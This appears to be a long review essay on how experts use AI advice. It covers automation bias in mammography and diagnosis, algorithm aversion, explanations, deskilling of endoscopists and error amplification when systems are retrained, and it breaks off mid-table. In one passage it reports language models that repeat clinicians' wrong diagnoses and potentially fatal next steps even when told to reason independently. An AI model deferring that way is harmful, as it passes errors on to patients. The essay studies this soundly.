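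How useful the AI appears also depends on what it is compared with. The Spanish family doctors had no reference materials, so it was easier for the assistant to make a difference. The 2024 physicians had their usual references in both groups, so that trial measured what GPT-4 added to them. In Kenya, Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think left less room for the tool to improve care.

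All these medical trials used GPT-4 or a closely related model, and newer models should have a larger lead over unaided physicians. If physicians using AI still closed 58% of that gap, an AI that scored 95% on Everett and colleagues' cases would raise their score from 75% to about 87%. That would be higher than the 82% they reached with GPT-4, but 8 points below the AI's score instead of 5.

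## Why do experts accept wrong AI advice and reject right advice?

An expert can lose the benefit of a good AI system by accepting its wrong advice or rejecting its right advice. Ordinary trials rarely show why either happens, because a case that misleads the AI may also mislead the expert. Many researchers therefore deliberately put errors in the AI's advice, so they know which advice is wrong and can see how experts respond to it.

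### Wrong advice about medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed an AI had produced it, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

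| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made a breast look more suspicious than it was.

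The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm, because right suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. The experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

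*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison, using a commercial AI's own errors. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and read them again six weeks later with the AI marking suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

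The AI had also marked 14 mammograms of healthy women, and on these the readers improved, correctly clearing 21% alone and 39% with AI. These images evidently looked suspicious to people too. The AI gives each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy breast on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did after the AI had marked areas with scores of 10% and 35%. The readers always worked without AI first, so seeing the same images again may explain part of each change, though it seems unlikely to explain so many newly missed cancers.

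Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% looks too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an earlier eye-tracking study, which found that AI improved detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas, so the same influence on attention is useful when the marks are in the right place.

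Experience may protect specialists better against an AI's wrong marks than against its missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without it. A specialist can examine a marked spot and see that it is harmless, but nothing prompts them to examine an unmarked one. The study is too small to be conclusive, with only 30 readings per group in each condition, but Taib and colleagues' experienced readers were also vulnerable to missing marks.

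How often experts appear to accept wrong AI advice also depends on whether researchers count all cases or only those where the AI was wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI errors misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its errors misled a pathologist. A hospital estimating harm to its patients needs the rate across all readings, but the rate per AI error is a better measure of automation bias, since it doesn't fall simply because the AI makes fewer errors.

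AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology led with six breast radiologists. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before reading the image, they followed the altered rating in 36% of cases. When they read the image first, they still gave up a correct answer for the altered rating in 34% of cases. Answering first therefore offered little protection, at least against errors small enough to be plausible.

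### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can generate arguments for its answer, and *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, though it describes this as untested. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of whether trained physicians would catch errors planted in such advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

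In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored 84.9% when the AI's recommendations were sound and 73.3% when half of them were flawed, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since only half the recommendations were flawed, the loss on those was probably about twice as large. This happened even though consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of physicians in each group did so, NEJM Clinician reported.

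Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done with none. The same team ran the closest follow-up, in 2026, which tested a remedy and gave both groups flawed advice, so it isn't an independent replication.

Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring but harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians saw patients with or without a chatbot's help. A computer program did little better than guessing when used to identify, from the physicians' notes, who had used the chatbot. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The result counts against wholesale copying, but a physician could accept one wrong suggestion in 50 visits without changing the general character of their notes.

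### Refusing right advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports five experiments on why people turn down accurate forecasts. In some, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Participants first saw the forecasts of an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

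In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Most participants in this work were not specialists.

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. Lay people followed it more when they believed it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

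These results are consistent with each other if much of the resistance comes from experts' confidence in their own judgment. People also discount advice from other people, and specialists usually have better reasons than most to trust themselves. A radiologist who ignores an AI might also have ignored a colleague. Showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires evidence that the expert would have taken the same advice from a person, and most clinical studies don't test that.

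Experts can make more errors by rejecting right AI advice than by following wrong advice, and clinical studies often find this pattern. In the knee MRI study, for example, radiologists lost far more correct answers by rejecting right advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, calls automatic endorsement the dominant failure of human–AI teams.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report a similar imbalance among 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the same questions.

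When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35% of the time. The first situation arose 171 times and the second only 48, so the physicians missed 61 correct answers by rejecting right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice.

### How radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own

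Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, in which good AI estimates produced no average gain, shows how one habit can lead to both mistakes. They compared the radiologists' final probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would give. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it can be written as:

final odds = odds from the radiologist's own reading × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

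The strength of a piece of evidence is its frequency in patients with the disease divided by its frequency in patients without it. A correct reasoner sets b, the weight on the AI's information, to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, as if b were below 1. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their reading although both came from the same X-ray, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

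Suppose that 10% of similar patients have fluid around the lungs, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist and the AI both respond to a shadow that is four times as common in patients with fluid as in those without. The radiologist also knows something from the patient's history that is twice as common in patients with fluid, and the AI detects a faint texture that is three times as common. The radiologist's evidence therefore multiplies the odds of fluid by 4 × 2 = 8, and the AI's multiplies them by 4 × 3 = 12.

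Counting each piece of evidence once gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the odds of disease are 24 to 9, or 73%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies 8 by 12, which counts the shadow twice, and gets odds of 96 to 9, or 91%. Among 100 such patients, this radiologist would expect 9 to be healthy, but 27 are.

Giving the AI less weight can hide this mistake. If b is 0.5, the AI's evidence counts as √12, or about 3.5, and the radiologist arrives at about 75%, which is almost right. But the right answer depends on how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist has already used.

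| What the AI's evidence consists of | Correct probability | Double counting, full weight | Double counting, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only things the radiologist has not seen | 91% | 91% | 75% |
| The shared shadow and the new texture | 73% | 91% | 75% |
| Only things the radiologist has already counted | 47% | 91% | 75% |

The radiologist who gives the AI half weight trusts it too little in the first case and far too much in the third, despite having the same attitude toward machines in both. Training this radiologist to trust the AI more would improve the first case and make the third worse. The radiologist needs to know how much of the AI's advice is new information, which a probability alone doesn't show.

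In the experiment, AI advice tended to improve radiologists' accuracy when the AI's prediction was confident and to reduce it when the prediction was uncertain. A radiologist whose own reading is sound gains little from a vague AI estimate and risks becoming less accurate by moving towards it.

### When the expert influences the AI

Experts can create the overlap by telling the AI what they think. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 often repeated the physician's diagnoses when it saw them first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 61 published cases with eight language models, several at more than one reasoning setting, for 21 versions in all. Each version worked on each case alone, then again after reading a clinician's possible diagnoses and next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis.

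Despite the instruction, the AI listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 94% of runs, up from 66%. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 versions included it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain must be copying, because they had been given the answer.

When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the model versions found it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model behind the AI Consult tool in Kenya, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning did not help every model family.

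The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that could delay care or hurt the patient, and experts graded how harmful each could be. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy in the three models tested.

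A physician may take an AI's agreement as confirmation even when the AI is repeating the physician's own diagnosis. Suppose the physician thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely. If an independent AI would name it in 80% of cases where the diagnosis is correct and 20% where it is wrong, the AI's agreement raises the probability to 80%. If the AI has read the physician's note and would name the diagnosis in 95% of cases where it is correct and 90% where it is wrong, agreement raises the probability only to 51%, though the reply could look the same to the physician.

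### Good and bad overrides in courts and child welfare

Judges and child-welfare screeners override algorithms in real cases, where they have information that an experiment's written vignettes leave out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding on pretrial release and could override it in either direction. As in the New York bail study, the researchers compared judges who had similar cases, this time to estimate how accurate the overrides were.

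About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than choosing at random whom to treat differently. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would have hidden the 10%, and a rule against overrides would have kept them from using what they knew.

Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. It also suggests that the others reacted more strongly to highly salient events, which are easy to remember but may have little bearing on the current defendant. Hearing a defendant in person gives every judge extra information, but much of it doesn't predict what the defendant will do.

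*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found more successful overrides in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs because of a technical fault and displayed scores that were too high or too low. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

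The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they still had the facts that the faulty score had distorted. A screener who gave some weight to their own reading of the case would depart from wrong scores more often, even without detecting an error, because wrong scores are further from the facts. This helps protect against faulty inputs, which an independent look at the records can reveal, but it offers less protection when the algorithm has the right facts and weighs them badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, so the study does not establish that the correctly calculated scores were good predictions.

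In both settings, good overrides depended on relevant facts that the displayed recommendation did not reflect, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. A judge who reacts to a memorable but irrelevant detail, though, may feel just as sure of having found such a fact. Human correction requires overrides to be right more often than wrong, so experts need both extra information and the ability to tell which of it matters.

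### Whether explanations help

Physicians often say they want to see the reasons behind an AI's advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) attributes much of their scepticism about language models to conclusions presented without visible evidence. An explanation could in principle help experts reject wrong advice by revealing its weak reasoning, and accept right advice by showing the good evidence behind it.

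In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found instead that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same system produces the advice and the explanation, and the explanation usually supports the advice, so a wrong answer can come with reasons that look as good as those for a right one. To tell them apart, the expert has to check the reasons against the case, which may take as much work as solving it without the AI.

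Clinicians can miss a flaw in an AI's advice even when an explanation points to it. In a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians judged the cause of patients' breathing failure with help from an AI. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation, and by 9.1 points when heatmaps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

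In Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the counts imply that at least two of the three saw support for 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore a useful but fairly weak sign that an answer was right.

The physicians relied on it heavily.

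| Situation | Citations seemed to support CORA | Citations did not seem to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger in the first column, where physicians abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a wrong one seemed well supported. The loss was larger in the second column, where the advice seemed unsupported. Physicians resisted nearly all of it when it was wrong, but they also rejected it 33 times when it was right. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in that column, so even its unsupported answers were right more often than the physicians' own. The ratings do not prove that citations caused the switches, since physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have rated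 its sources more generously.

Heatmaps did better in Pesapane's mammography experiment, where adding them cut the rate at which radiologists followed altered ratings from 36% to 18%. But the radiologists had already read the same images without heatmaps, so practice may have contributed. It may matter more that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's ratings by hand. The heatmaps presumably still showed what the unaltered system had responded to, so they could contradict the false ratings beside them. When a real system mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, its heatmap is likely to highlight that tissue and so support the error. Pesapane himself warns, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

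Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw such probabilities and did not benefit on average, but the endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study used the AI's confidence well.

A warning from a different source seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models had rated the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be as small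 as 1.4 points.

The paper calls this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information about which advice was wrong. Unlike an explanation, that information came from outside the system whose answer was in doubt. The traffic light would help less with errors that all the models shared, and the planted errors may have been unusually easy for other models to catch. Berger and colleagues' tentative finding that explanations help people who also learn the right answers fits the idea that outside information helps, because the right answers also come from outside the system.

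### Time pressure, workload and rare errors

Checking advice takes attention, and experts have to divide theirs among many tasks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey compared studies of automation bias from aviation, medicine and the military. They argued that the bias arises because busy operators check the machine less when other work needs their attention more.

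In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assisted judgments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These 38 were about 7% of all the judgments, and the rate was the same under time pressure. When the pathologists followed bad advice, their estimates appeared to be further from the truth under time pressure, but there were too few cases for a firm test.

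Workload can also lead experts to reject advice. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed older rule-based systems that warn doctors about prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Someone who sees many pointless warnings has good reason to stop reading them closely, and will then miss the important one. Designers of mammography AI could leave fewer cancers unmarked by having the system mark more areas, but Taib and colleagues' readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over a case with none.

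People also pay less attention to work that the AI appears to have finished. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians each spent about eight hours labelling medical terms in patients' notes. When they selected a term and the system suggested labels, they usually noticed if the suggestions were inadequate and searched for a better label. When the system had already labelled some terms, they corrected wrong labels but added fewer of their own, and believed they had been thorough. A clinician asked to approve a completed draft may similarly correct its errors but miss what it leaves out.

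All of this is harder because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe raised the same point about mammography in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), where he said that about 0.4% of North American screening patients have cancer.

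If an AI misses one in ten of those cancers, a radiologist checking its results would encounter a missed cancer about once in 2,500 mammograms, or once every ten weeks at 50 mammograms a day. Errors were far more common in the experiments, where the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and in three of six cases in Qazi and colleagues' trials. The experiments therefore greatly exaggerate how often experts receive wrong advice. They may also underestimate how often experts would follow wrong advice in practice, because a radiologist who has seen 2,000 correct results in a row has much less reason to doubt the next one.

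## What happens to the collaboration over months and years?

A typical experiment on human–AI teams lasts one session of about 30 cases, which is too short for either member to change much. In a hospital, a doctor may work with the same system for years. Over that time, the doctor can lose skills that the system has taken over, and the system can start learning from its own mistakes. A new version may fail on cases the doctor hasn't learned to watch, or become so accurate that the doctor has little left to add.

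### Why automation weakens the person who has to take over

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial plant can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who only watches gets out of practice, but taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has gone wrong.

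Watching the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

The operators in Bainbridge's time had run their plants by hand before the plants were automated. She warned that the next generation would lack those skills. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

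Research on pilots gives some idea of which skills fade. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation left pilots' hand-flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. However, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) found in *Flying the Needles* that airline pilots who got less practice at manual flying were worse at it. For experts who supervise AI, losing the ability to diagnose a failure matters more than losing manual skill, because checking an AI's diagnoses takes little manual skill.

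### Did AI make experienced endoscopists worse?

The best-known medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop bowel cancer.

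Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. In a trial at these centres, the date determined whether the AI was switched on, so doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

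Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. A trial comparing only those days with the unaided ones would have credited the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, although both rates were below what the doctors had achieved before it arrived. (The shortfall on the AI days could be due to chance.)

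Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

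Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the two that started near 22% fell much less. Some of that centre's early success may have been luck, in which case its rate would have dropped anyway.

Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues also object that two other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the average number of adenomas found per examination, which fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, close to the 21% fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas barely changed, but doctors find so few of these that the study could have missed a large change in either direction.

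If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Someone with decades of practice seems unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the image when AI was on. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose a more benign explanation called skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting polyps less and put the effort into other parts of the examination, which becomes dangerous only if they later have to work without the AI. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers described their study as a source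 of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

### What the follow-up studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

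| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed clearly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced group, though, the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 5. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

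Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A lapse in attention could disappear once a doctor no longer expects help.

A Japanese study counts against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also switched between working with and without it. Their unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. But the study covered only one hospital, and three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the research team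 included people who had developed the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese study, notes that doctors found both larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the AI, with cancers found more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with tiny growths that seldom matter. The study matched patients on their characteristics but did not assign them at random, so the patients examined with the AI may still have differed from those examined without it. If the letter is right, a rising detection rate could hide worse care while the AI is on.

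AI can still raise the detection rate in routine practice. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on American veterans' hospitals that received the devices in random order. The detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at 42 sites with the devices and fell by 0.7 points at 97 sites without them. The researchers did not establish whether doctors at the sites with the devices became worse at working unaided.

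Earlier tools did not always weaken their users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a diagnostic AI can take over the expert's judgment, while a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate.

### Never acquiring the skill

A trainee endoscopist who starts with AI may never gain the skill that a colleague with 28 years' experience could lose. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) call the trainee's problem never-skilling and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than de-skilling. It would also be harder to detect, because a trainee has no earlier unaided score for comparison.

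Studies of trainees often measure how well they perform while using AI rather than what they learn from it. Oettl and colleagues describe radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used an AI tool, and agreed with one another 22% more. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials of trainees working with the AI switched on. In both, trainees performed better with help, but they could have done so by looking where the AI pointed, without learning anything.

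The Norwegian study did test its inexperienced doctors after removing the AI. Their raw rate ended 4.4 points above where it began, but this gain disappeared after adjusting for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group had also been gaining experience for well over a year by then, so if the AI had slowed their learning, ordinary practice might have made up for it.

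Experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence of harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Developers who asked the assistant how things worked did better than those who had it write the code.

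In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The clinicians in Kenya who triggered fewer alerts over time may have benefited in the same way, since they wrote down their own decisions before they saw any alert.

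### When the AI's errors return as training data

When experts lose skill, their decisions also become worse training data for the AI. Developers often retrain medical systems on the diagnoses that doctors record. Once doctors start using the AI, some of those diagnoses come from the AI itself, including some of its mistakes.

Suppose an AI mistakes an old scar on a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and a busy doctor accepts the diagnosis and enters it in the patient's record. The developers later train the next version on that record as an example of pneumonia. The label looks like an independent expert opinion, although the doctor only accepted the AI's suggestion. The new version is more confident that such scars are pneumonia, so the next doctor is less likely to object.

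George Adam and colleagues (2022) call this process error amplification. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, they simulated it with clinical data and found that updates meant to improve a system could make it worse, because each version inherited errors that clinicians had accepted from the previous one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the experts. Let c be the share of the AI's errors that experts correct, and let n be the rate of new errors that each retraining adds. Assume that the experts never spoil a right answer, that the developers train each version only on the latest records, and that it learns any error left in them. The next version's error rate is then:

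next error rate = (1 − c) × current error rate + n

The error rate stops rising when it reaches n / c. The table shows the case where the first version learned from clean labels and has an error rate of 2%, and n is also 2%.

| Share of errors corrected (c) | After 1 update | After 5 updates | After 10 updates | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10% |
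| 5% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 17.2% | 40% |

Halving the share of errors that experts correct doubles the eventual error rate. Deskilling and automation bias would therefore allow wrong diagnoses both to reach patients and to be learned by the next version of the AI system.

If the hospital tests each new version against recent diagnoses in its records, it might not notice the inherited errors, because they will match those diagnoses. In this example, every version would appear to have a 2% error rate, even after ten updates.

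Training on outcomes such as biopsy results removes some of this danger, but the AI's advice can alter outcomes too. If doctors save many patients because an AI warned them, a retrained system may learn that those patients' alarming test results are harmless, much as the pneumonia system did with asthma.

When doctors respond well to a system's good advice, they change the data on which it is later retrained, which can make the system worse. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining on the changed data, a system for predicting death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms.

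One proposed safeguard is to mark every record the AI may have influenced, noting which version the doctor saw, what it advised and whether the doctor had already given an opinion. Developers could then leave marked records out of training or give them less weight. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes scoring each record from 0 to 1 for how likely its diagnosis code is to reflect the patient's real condition, and adding a separate component to stop predictions from feeding back into training data. Nobody has tested these designs in a working hospital, and Stummer warns that the score could seem more precise than it is.

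Marking also becomes less useful as the AI spreads. If doctors use it for nearly every patient, few unmarked records remain, and those may come from unusual cases or from doctors who dislike the system. A hospital could still collect labels that the current version had not influenced by having doctors read a random sample of scans without the AI. At 100,000 scans a year, a 5% sample would provide 5,000 of these labels. If the AI is more accurate than the doctors, they can look at its answer after recording their own, so that these patients still benefit from it.

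### Updates that move the errors

Experts who work with a system for long enough may learn where it fails. An update can make that knowledge wrong even if it makes the system more accurate.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, of which 200 show an implant. Her AI is right on all 800 ordinary scans and wrong on all 200 implant scans. She has learned this, so she accepts its answers on the ordinary scans and reads the implant scans herself, getting 85% of them right. Then a new AI replaces it that is right on every implant scan but wrong on 100 ordinary ones. If nobody tells her what has changed, she will keep working as before.

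| Version | AI right on ordinary scans | AI right on implant scans | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
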